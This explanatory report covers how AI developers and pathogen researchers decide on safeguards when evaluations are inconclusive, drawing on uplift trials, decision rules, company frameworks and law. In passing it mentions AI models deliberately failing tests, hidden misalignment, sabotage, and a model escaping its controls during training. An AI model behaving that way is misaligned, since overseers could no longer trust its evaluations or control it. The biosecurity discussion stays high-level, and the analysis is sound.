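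The most serious gap in written tests is that they don't measure hands-on skill. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. A model that writes a perfect plan may still be of little use to someone who contaminates every sample. Even a poor score on a written test is reassuring only if an attacker would need the model's help with what the test covers. A novice with a good published protocol might need help only when something goes wrong at the bench.

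### What a run of failures proves

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the success rate *p* at which the chance of *n* straight failures falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The approximation 3/*n* comes from this formula. For 30 failures in 30 attempts, the formula gives 9.5%, so a model that succeeds almost one time in ten could still produce this result. Excluding a success rate of 1% takes 299 straight failures, and a single success in about that many attempts would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

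The attempts also have to be independent and typical of what an attacker would do. Thirty attempts at each of ten questions provide less information than 300 different questions, because a model that lacks one fact will fail all 30 attempts at the question that needs it. Those failures are weak evidence about whether an attacker who needs a different fact would succeed.

If the true rate is 9.5%, a user who makes five independent attempts has about a 39% chance of at least one success. This matters only if the user can tell which attempt succeeded. On the creative biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 45%, but it scored 81% when Anthropic counted only the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic considers the average more realistic because an attacker would not know which answer was right. This seems reasonable for biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory. It would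 be a poor assumption for a cyberattack, because the attacker can see whether an attempt opened the target system.

Some safety targets are too strict to verify by repeated trials. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Ruling out that level of risk by observation alone would take about 30 million years of safe operation. A developer instead has to argue step by step that the risk is lower, and every step introduces assumptions that could be wrong.

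### Why "no significant difference" does not exclude a danger

Human trials measure uplift by comparing a group given a model with a group that has only the internet. Researchers usually test whether the difference between the groups is statistically significant, meaning larger than chance alone would plausibly produce. A small trial can easily miss a large effect. With three people in each group, for example, the difference would almost never be significant, however dangerous the model was. A non-significant result therefore doesn't show that the model made no difference, though readers often interpret it that way.

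A better method is to set a margin before the trial, equal to the smallest uplift that the evaluators would consider dangerous, such as a doubling of the success rate. Afterwards they calculate a 95% confidence interval, the range of uplifts reasonably compatible with the data, and rule out the danger only if the whole interval lies below the margin. Medical researchers use the same approach in non-inferiority trials to show that a cheaper drug is not much worse than the standard one.

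If a developer can clear a model by finding no significant difference, it has a reason to run a small trial. If the interval must instead fall below a margin, the developer has a reason to recruit more people, because a small trial produces a wide interval that probably extends past the margin and so fails to rule out the danger. The evaluators must choose the margin before they see the data. Otherwise, they could pick one just above the top of whatever interval they got.

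### The largest laboratory trial

The best public evidence on hands-on work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological content. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that model the creation of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions.

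The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant. Because so few people succeeded, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model afterwards that pooled the results from all the tasks. If the model's assumptions are right, each of its 95% credible intervals has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

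| Outcome | Success with AI relative to internet alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, as observed | 0.79 times | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Core tasks, pooled model | 1.32 times | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, pooled model | 1.42 times | 0.74 to 2.62 |

All three results would have excluded a threefold uplift if that had been the margin, but none excludes a doubling. Hong and colleagues set no such margin because they designed the trial to detect an improvement, not to rule one out. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Two more successes in the AI group would have changed the observed ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

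A trial would have to be much larger to reliably rule out a doubling. If 6.6% of people succeed with or without AI, a standard calculation shows that the trial would need about 460 people per group to have an 80% chance of keeping the interval below two. That is six times as many as Hong and colleagues had in what was already the largest trial of its kind. An easier final task would reduce the number needed, but it would also be less like what evaluators fear.

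Other results in the trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants grew cells successfully, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they took about six days less. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. But the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models probably gave novices a modest benefit that was rarely enough for them to complete the whole sequence within eight weeks.

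Elicitation was a problem in this trial too. Although everyone had four hours of training in using AI models, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Someone with more practice might have got more out of the same models. In other ways the work was easier than an attacker's, because the researchers provided the laboratory and supplies and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The results also apply only to models from mid-2025, and later models are considerably more capable.

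A very small trial can rule out little, as an earlier pilot shows. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory trial with eight people and basic procedures. The company saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without a model. If the control group can already do the task, a model can hardly improve the results. Anthropic did not count the trial as strong evidence in either direction.

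### A fourfold gain on written tasks

AI models help novices much more on written and computer-based problems. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult problems of this kind from eight tests and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with results from human experts, novices with AI models beat the experts, who had used the internet but no AI.

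Both trials used models of roughly the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the difference between 1.42 and 4.16 probably has more to do with the tasks than with the models. Written help may still be useful to an attacker, because a novice who understands the problem may eventually learn to handle the equipment, and eight weeks is a short time to learn laboratory work. But the two results show why an evaluator should not assume that the uplift measured in a written test will be the same in a laboratory.

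Zhang and colleagues' trial also has weaknesses. Ten people did the multiple-choice and short written tasks, and 47 others did the coding tasks. A few participants found questions from two of the tests online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those tests early. More importantly, the AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. The novices must sometimes have ignored or spoiled good advice, so even a fourfold gain may understate what a more skilful user could achieve.

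### The trial behind the Claude Opus 4 decision

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven major AI developers to have reported a human uplift trial for biological weapons by July 2025, which it ran for the Claude 4 models. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a list of the key steps.

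Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. The control group scored 25% on average (±13 points), compared with 42% (±11) for people with Sonnet 4 and 63% (±13) for people with Opus 4. Anthropic reports these as uplifts of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Every participant still made at least one critical mistake.

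Opus 4's result of 2.53 was below the limit of 2.8, but Anthropic decided it was too close to rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards. The uncertainty in the scores supports this decision. If the margins of 13 points describe the spread between individual participants, which is the most favourable reading, then with about nine people in each group the 95% interval for Opus 4 would run from roughly 1.8 to 3.6, well past the limit. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives about 1.2 to 2.5, entirely below it. If the margins instead describe the uncertainty in the averages, both intervals would be wider, and Sonnet 4 might not have passed either.

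The trial could hardly have produced a fivefold uplift, because if the control group scores 25%, even perfect plans from the other group would be only four times as good. Anthropic's alternative limit was a raw gain of 80 percentage points, but the largest possible gain was 75. The trial could therefore clear a model or fail to clear it, but it could not have shown that a model exceeded either limit. A future trial would need a harder task, on which the control group scored much lower, or a limit that accounts for the control group's score.

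Anthropic considered a written plan a much weaker proxy for real danger than laboratory work, but kept a similar threshold to be cautious. This makes sense for a rule-out test, since a model that barely helps with the plan is unlikely to help much with the whole project. It also means that a score above 2.8 is much weaker evidence about real attacks than it appears.

### Newer trials and the same uncertainty

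Later tests used people with more training. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a protocol for producing a known virus. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would make the procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the group using its Claude Mythos Preview model had averaged fewer than 1.8 such mistakes. The 12 people in this group averaged 4.3, and the model working alone with additional tools averaged 4.0.

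In a rough calculation that assumes equally difficult checks and independent mistakes, a group averaging 4.3 mistakes would produce a flawless protocol less than 1% of the time, while a group averaging 1.8 would do so about 15% of the time. In reality, mistakes cluster, because one person may understand the procedure well while another misunderstands it from the start. A group with a poor average can therefore include someone who comes close to succeeding. For a threshold about what a single determined person could do, the best protocols matter at least as much as the average.

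Although Mythos Preview fell short in this trial, Anthropic considered it "hard to be confident" about whether the model had crossed CB-1, its threshold for known weapons. This was partly because of ratings from a panel of more than a dozen experts, who explored attack scenarios with the model and scored its help from 0 to 4. Anthropic had decided that a median of 2 would be a meaningful sign of CB-1 capability, and the median was 2. No expert gave a 4, which meant help comparable to that of a world-leading specialist. This supported the conclusion that the model was below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons.

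In June 2026, Anthropic still judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. For Mythos 5.1 in September, it added an exercise in which five teams used the model to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists, and three had general microbiologists. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs.

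Using a beneficial task to study a dangerous ability was clever, but the study does not directly measure uplift. No group worked without the model, so nobody can tell how far apart the specialists and generalists would have been on their own, although seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The graders' difficulty also does not prove that the two kinds of team were equally good. With only five plans, the graders could have missed a large difference, just as a small trial cannot rule out a large uplift.

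Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below the CB-2 threshold mainly because it produced few original ideas, judged strategy poorly and made mistakes that only an expert would notice. Anthropic did not try to determine whether the model had crossed the CB-1 threshold. Earlier, less capable models already had the safeguards for CB-1, so Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having crossed it too.

### Estimating the risk of a laboratory-made pandemic

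Reviewers of pathogen research estimate the probability of each step from an experiment to a pandemic and multiply these probabilities, because they cannot repeatedly release a modified virus and count how often a pandemic follows. The resulting estimate can vary enormously with the inputs.

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby made one such estimate in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), for experiments that could make a dangerous influenza virus spread easily between people. They used US records of infections among workers in high-containment laboratories to estimate a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory per year. They put the chance that such an infection would spread widely at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a risk of about 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year. They thought a pandemic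 might kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, so the higher probability implies 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that a laboratory does this work.

The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory had made an H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He objected that the infection records came from a wide range of laboratories and did not reflect the precautions in his. His laboratory had additional containment, vaccinated its staff, and had antiviral drugs and isolation procedures ready in case of exposure. After he accounted for these measures, his estimate fell to less than one pandemic in tens of billions of years.

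The two estimates differ by a factor of about ten million. Most of the difference comes from the chance that a worker becomes infected and the chance that the infection then spreads beyond the laboratory. Fouchier was right that a well-run laboratory should be safer than the average one, but multiplying the effects of many precautions can produce a misleadingly small number. If five precautions each fail independently one time in a hundred, all five will fail together one time in ten billion. However, a worker who does not notice her exposure will not take the drugs or go into isolation, so a single mistake defeats several precautions at once.

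A good safety record cannot settle the disagreement. After 2,000 laboratory-years without a pandemic, the 95% upper bound on the risk would still be about 0.15% per laboratory-year, which is above Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate. Both sides also had a stake in the answer, since Lipsitch and Inglesby were arguing for a moratorium and Fouchier was defending his own field.

In *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2016), Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that the US government hired during its pause in funding for such experiments, concentrated on relative risk. It compared a modified virus with the original under the same laboratory conditions, because there was too little data on how often people make mistakes in high-containment laboratories to estimate an absolute probability reliably. Some changes, such as making certain viruses more transmissible, could increase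 the risk considerably, while others would add little.

This comparison avoids much of the dispute about accident rates, because the same rate applies to both viruses and largely cancels out. It can help reviewers decide which experiments deserve the closest attention, but they cannot use it to judge whether the total risk is acceptable. A tenfold increase would raise a risk of 0.01% per year to 0.1%, which would be alarming for a possible pandemic. If Fouchier's estimate were right, the same increase would still leave less than one pandemic in billions of years.

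## Deciding what to do when the tests are inconclusive

Someone who has to decide about a model or an experiment may receive a test score in the inconclusive range, or two expert estimates that are far apart. She can still compare what a safeguard would cost with the harm it would probably prevent. On that comparison, she should apply the safeguard if

*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that the dangerous capability is present, *L* is the expected loss if it is present and unguarded, *r* is the share of that loss that the safeguard would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the safeguard. This rule allows for safeguards that work only partly. It also counts their cost in every case, since a company pays for a filter whether or not the danger turns out to be real.

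### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer cannot rule out that its new model would help attackers. Let *p* be the probability that the model has this capability. If it does and the developer releases it without protection, the expected loss is $10 billion a year. Filters and monitoring would prevent 80% of the loss and cost $0.3 billion a year, so they are worth their cost if *p* is above 0.3 / (10 × 0.8), or 3.75%. Withholding the model would prevent the whole loss but cost $5 billion a year, so compared with unprotected release, it is worth its cost only if *p* is above 50%.

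| Probability that the capability is present | Net benefit of filters | Net benefit of a full stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$0.14 billion | −$4.8 billion |
| 10% | +$0.5 billion | −$4 billion |
| 60% | +$4.5 billion | +$1 billion |
| 100% | +$7.7 billion | +$5 billion |

A safeguard that causes little disruption is therefore justified at a much lower probability of danger than a pause is. A developer who thinks there is a 10% chance of danger should install the filters rather than pause.

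The table also shows that an option can pass the rule without being the best choice. At 60%, a full stop is better than doing nothing, but the filters are better still. Even if the capability were certain, stopping would prevent only $2 billion more in losses than the filters and would cost $4.7 billion more. If the possible loss were much larger, such as *L* = $100 billion, a full stop would beat the filters at any probability above 23.5%. A decision-maker should therefore compare a full stop with the best cheaper safeguard, and not only with an unguarded release.

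Real costs are harder to estimate. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. It also paused reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI did not give a dollar figure for either measure, but monitoring, unlike a pause, lets the work continue.

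### Where the rule fails

A test result alone doesn't determine *p*, which also depends on how well the task represents a real attack and how good the elicitation was. Developers often give such probabilities in words. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* describes one kind of hidden misalignment in its models as "very unlikely", which could mean a probability above or below the 3.75% break-even point in the invented example.

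The decision-maker does not need an exact figure. If the experts' estimates run from 10% to 40%, any figure in that range justifies the filters but not a full stop. The rule gives a clear answer unless the range includes the break-even point, as it would if the estimates ran from 1% to 20%. Less burdensome safeguards have another advantage here, because their lower break-even point is more likely to fall below the whole range.

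The expected loss *L* can be even less certain than *p*. Suppose the $10 billion comes entirely from a 0.1% yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster. There have been too few past disasters to distinguish that chance from 1% or 0.01%. Yet at 1% the break-even probability for the filters falls to 0.375%, and at 0.01% it rises to 37.5%. Some risks may not have a stable average. If disasters ten times as large are only ten times as rare, each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount to *L*, and the total depends on the size at which the assessor stops counting.

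An average also hides a difference that matters to most people. Society could absorb a loss of $10 billion every year but might never recover from one of $10 trillion. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework partly reflects this difference by setting capability thresholds only for harms that people would feel immediately or could not feasibly remedy.

The rule adds up costs and harms as if they all fell on one person. In the example, a company that pays the full $0.3 billion for filters but would bear only a tenth of the loss breaks even at a probability of 37.5%, ten times the figure for society as a whole. If it would bear only 3% of the loss, the filters would cost it more than they saved even if the capability were certain. The company's managers could therefore estimate every number honestly and still make the wrong decision for everyone else.

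### Whether to wait for another test

More testing is worthwhile only if some possible result would change the decision. In the same example with *p* at 10%, the developer would install the filters. A perfect test would have a 90% chance of showing that the model was harmless and saving $0.3 billion a year, so it would be worth up to $0.27 billion if the result held for a year.

Now suppose that the test never raises a false alarm but misses 30% of the models that have the capability. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the capability. The test would clear 30 of these along with all 900 harmless models, so a model that passed would have a 30 in 930, or 3.2%, chance of being dangerous. This is just below the break-even point, so the developer could drop the filters, but the test would be worth only about $39 million. If the test missed 40% of dangerous models, the chance after a pass would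 be 4.3%. The developer would then keep the filters whatever the result, and the test would be worth nothing for this decision. Weak elicitation raises the miss rate, so it can make even a cheap test a waste of money.

In the example, withholding the model for a month to wait for the test would cost about $0.4 billion, more than even a perfect result is worth. The developer would do better to release the model with filters and run the test while it is in use.

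This advice assumes that the developer can change its mind later. Once it publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them or add a filter to other people's copies, just as a scientist can't withdraw a dangerous method after publishing it. This makes an extra test before release much more valuable. OpenAI requires a new assessment if a significant change, such as releasing the weights or letting users train the model further, means the existing one no longer reasonably applies.

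### Who decides at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company, makes the first judgement. Under the Preparedness Framework, staff send the group a report on the model's test results. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside evaluators. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group reviews the planned safeguards and recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or strengthening them.

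The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. SAG has little power to stop a release, and OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership appoints SAG's members for one-year terms, appoints its chair, and can decide without it.

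The reliability of SAG's advice also depends on the staff who do the testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company wrote that SAG "may" review the resulting decisions, which leaves open how often it does.

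The Preparedness Framework does not specify what SAG should recommend if the deep dive is also inconclusive. In practice, OpenAI has treated such models as having crossed the threshold, as it did with Astra in August. For a model that fails tests on purpose, the framework suggests better elicitation or a conservative upper estimate of its capabilities. OpenAI also wants SAG's recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, which resembles Steel's requirement to prefer the less burdensome precaution.

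OpenAI's rule for alarms during training and testing is much more definite. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Briefly pausing one training run is much less disruptive than withholding a model, so it makes sense to require less evidence for a pause.

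The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but one executive might take this to allow a 1% chance that the safeguards fail and another might take it to allow 10%, and both could claim to have followed the framework.

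### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's process centres on a Risk Report, published every three to six months. Internal experts draft it, and a separate group of staff looks for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the company's directors.

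The board and the trust normally learn of the decision after the executives have made it. But they must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on a marginal-risk argument, which holds that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already create. This exception is sensible because an executive under commercial pressure would find that argument especially convenient.

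Anthropic's policy set a threshold for a model's ability to automate AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write a detailed case identifying the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them. According to its log of policy changes, Anthropic judged on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model (Anthropic, 2026).

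This was an easy way to deal with doubt. Writing an unnecessary report takes some staff time, but it spares the company a long argument about whether the model has crossed the threshold. The same approach would be much harder to follow if crossing the threshold required a pause.

### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Earlier versions had committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic had expected tests to show when a model needed the next set of safeguards, but its models had reached a point where the tests neither confirmed nor ruled out a dangerous capability. The new version relies less on deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. It requires each Risk Report to describe the model's abilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and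 to explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

The advantage of the change is that a company can judge whether a risk is acceptable without first settling an unanswerable question about a threshold. But it removes the point at which the company has to act. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to apply stronger safeguards if it could not show that a model was safely below a threshold. Under the new policy, a similar failure is one consideration in a broad judgement, although Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse.

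Anthropic's main reason for dropping the unconditional pledge was a collective action problem. The company argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

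In terms of the decision rule, Anthropic was arguing that competitors reduce *r*. Suppose attackers switch to a rival's unprotected model and still cause half of the harm that a safeguard would have prevented. In the invented example, *r* for the filters falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and their break-even probability doubles to 7.5%. A full stop would then prevent at most $5 billion of loss and cost $5 billion, so it would never be worthwhile. The argument is therefore much stronger against a pause than against filters.

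This argument also applies better to some dangers than to others. A terrorist may be able to switch to another company's model, but if a developer's own model escapes its controls during training, a rival's carelessness does nothing to reduce the harm. Every developer can also make the same argument about the others, and if they all accept it, none will pause.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with commitments that depend on its competitors:

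| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs |
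| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" originally meant that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies. This is a serious weakness because its promises to delay take effect only when the evidence about competitors is clear. Anthropic used to treat uncertainty about a model as a reason for caution, but its promise to delay now doesn't apply when it is unsure about competitors.

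OpenAI's framework also makes an exception for careless competitors, but it reverses the burden of proof. The company may relax its safeguards only if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. If it does not know what a competitor is doing, its safeguards stay in place. Even with confirmation, it must conclude that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

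The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. The blogger thezvi describes this criticism in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, along with the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who listed decisions that had put the company at a disadvantage, including strict filtering of biological content and a delay to its Mythos model. These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic has been willing to accept disadvantages for the sake of caution, but they do not resolve Calvin's complaint, because without a commitment the company can decide differently next time.

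In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In November, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei announced another delay, postponing the first stage of training the company's next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Six weeks is substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, which suggests that some unilateral pauses are possible despite competition. But Anthropic chose when to pause and for how long, so the delay is weak evidence of what it would do if a test result required a longer one.

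The rewritten policy also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic describes as different from hard commitments. One goal was to become better at finding ways around its own filters for chemical and biological weapons than all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. A public goal can evidently motivate useful work, but Anthropic set this one, compared the results and declared success itself.

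### What European and Californian law adds

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs it must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and, before going ahead, determine whether its model stays within that level. It must also include a safety margin for uncertainty, for example in case its tests missed some of the model's ability, the model improves after the assessment, or users get around the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must take further measures, which may include withholding the model.

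This requirement makes inconclusive evidence part of the decision, but each company still chooses the size of its margin, so two signatories with the same results could decide differently.

OpenAI treats a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule out that a model has crossed it, and offers this practice as an example of a safety margin. Its Frontier Governance Framework also requires a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification. This requirement may be more useful than the margin because it gives later reviewers something specific to check.

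California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The law makes formerly voluntary promises binding but leaves most of their content to the company. A developer that promises to halt whenever it cannot rule out a capability takes on a much stricter legal duty than one that promises to use its overall judgement. The law may therefore discourage precise if-then commitments, which are most useful when evidence is unclear.

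Companies can also choose which promises to make enforceable. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 and keeps the more ambitious Preparedness Framework separate. Anthropic also handles its legal duties in a separate compliance framework. According to thezvi, Calvin argues that this framework is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally.

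The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The filters in the invented example cost 300 times as much each year, so the fine alone would not give a company enough reason to install them. Publicity and the risk of other lawsuits may matter more. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code requires a developer to get anyone's permission before releasing a model. The US policy on pathogen research, by contrast, requires an independent review before an agency may fund potential DGOF work.

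### Companies that assess their own models

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the person who makes or shares in the final decision about safety is also responsible for the company's revenue. This conflict of interest matters most when the evidence is unclear. A chief executive would find it hard to ignore a test in which a model plainly helped novices make a weapon. But if the staff estimate that *p* is 5% and the break-even point is 3.75%, an honest but slightly more optimistic reading of one trial is enough to justify removing the safeguard.

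Anthropic tries to protect staff who might object. They can report suspected violations anonymously and see the Risk Reports without most of the redactions, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. The firm does not judge whether the decisions were right, so a reckless decision could pass the review if the company had followed every step.

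External review of Risk Reports goes further, because the reviewers examine the reasoning and publish their disagreements. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. Under the February policy, this review was required only if a report covered a highly capable model and the public version left out information needed to judge the risk. It could also come too late to influence the executives, since the reviewers received the report up to a week after the board did and then had 30 days to comment. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers, which makes it harder for management to choose a sympathetic reviewer.

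Outside reviewers can be useful even when they agree with a company's conclusion. According to thezvi, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, questioned the methods in one of Anthropic's risk reports but accepted that the risk was low. Such a review gives readers reason not to trust the same methods when the risk is higher.

Reviewers also need measurements they can check. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's proposal that companies be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed an agreed capability limit. OpenAI suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But outsiders could not verify the figures OpenAI published, because they came from its internal code. Its chief scientist also acknowledged that such figures are hard to compare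 between laboratories. The proposal did not specify who would enforce the limits.

Amodei's proposals from November would give outsiders much more power. As Mathur describes them, developers would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Regulators could block a release, or even training, if they considered the risk unacceptable.

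Such a regulator would have its own bias, toward caution. The public would blame it for a disaster it failed to prevent, but few people would notice if a medicine arrived two years late because the regulator had blocked a useful model. It might therefore demand safeguards even when *p* was well below the break-even point. Requiring both the regulator and companies to publish their estimates of *p*, *L*, *r* and *C* would make it easier to challenge a regulator that was too cautious or a company that was too optimistic.

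## Pausing pathogen research while the risk is assessed

Stopping the work is the most restrictive safeguard. In pathogen research, scientists or governments have done this at least four times when they could not rule out a disaster. Biologists asked one another to stop in 1974 and 2012, and the US government stopped paying for certain experiments in 2014 and 2025. A pause delays useful research for as long as it lasts, so its value depends on how much danger it removes and whether anyone uses the time to gather evidence or develop a less restrictive safeguard.

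### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species into recombinant DNA and copy it inside bacteria. They usually used a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, whose relatives live in the human gut. Nobody knew whether a bacterium carrying DNA from a tumour virus, for example, could colonize people and give them cancer. The organisms were new, so there were no past infections to study.

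In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that they did not naturally carry, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They urged caution about other animal DNA but did not ask anyone to stop using it, and they did not ask for limits on the rest of the field. They had no power to enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

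Researchers made almost no measurements of the risk over the next seven months, and when about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, they still could not say how dangerous the experiments were. They made progress by asking which precautions would be enough for each experiment if the worst plausible guess about it were true. One answer was biological containment, which means using bacteria too weakened to survive outside the laboratory. If a physical barrier fails, for example because a worker forgets to close a cabinet, the bacteria that escape should still die. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume with suitable containment and that a few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous pathogens, should wait.

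The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned this idea into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of laboratory protection and three levels of weakened host. DNA from harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* needed only the lowest level of each. Scientists feared that primate DNA might carry viruses that infect people, so researchers working with it had to use either the strictest laboratory with a moderately weakened host or a slightly less strict laboratory with the weakest host. The guidelines still barred six kinds of experiment, including the deliberate release of recombinant organisms.

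Most of the reassuring evidence came later. In 1979, for example, NIH researchers reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. NIH began to relax the rules that year. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to see the episode as an overreaction.

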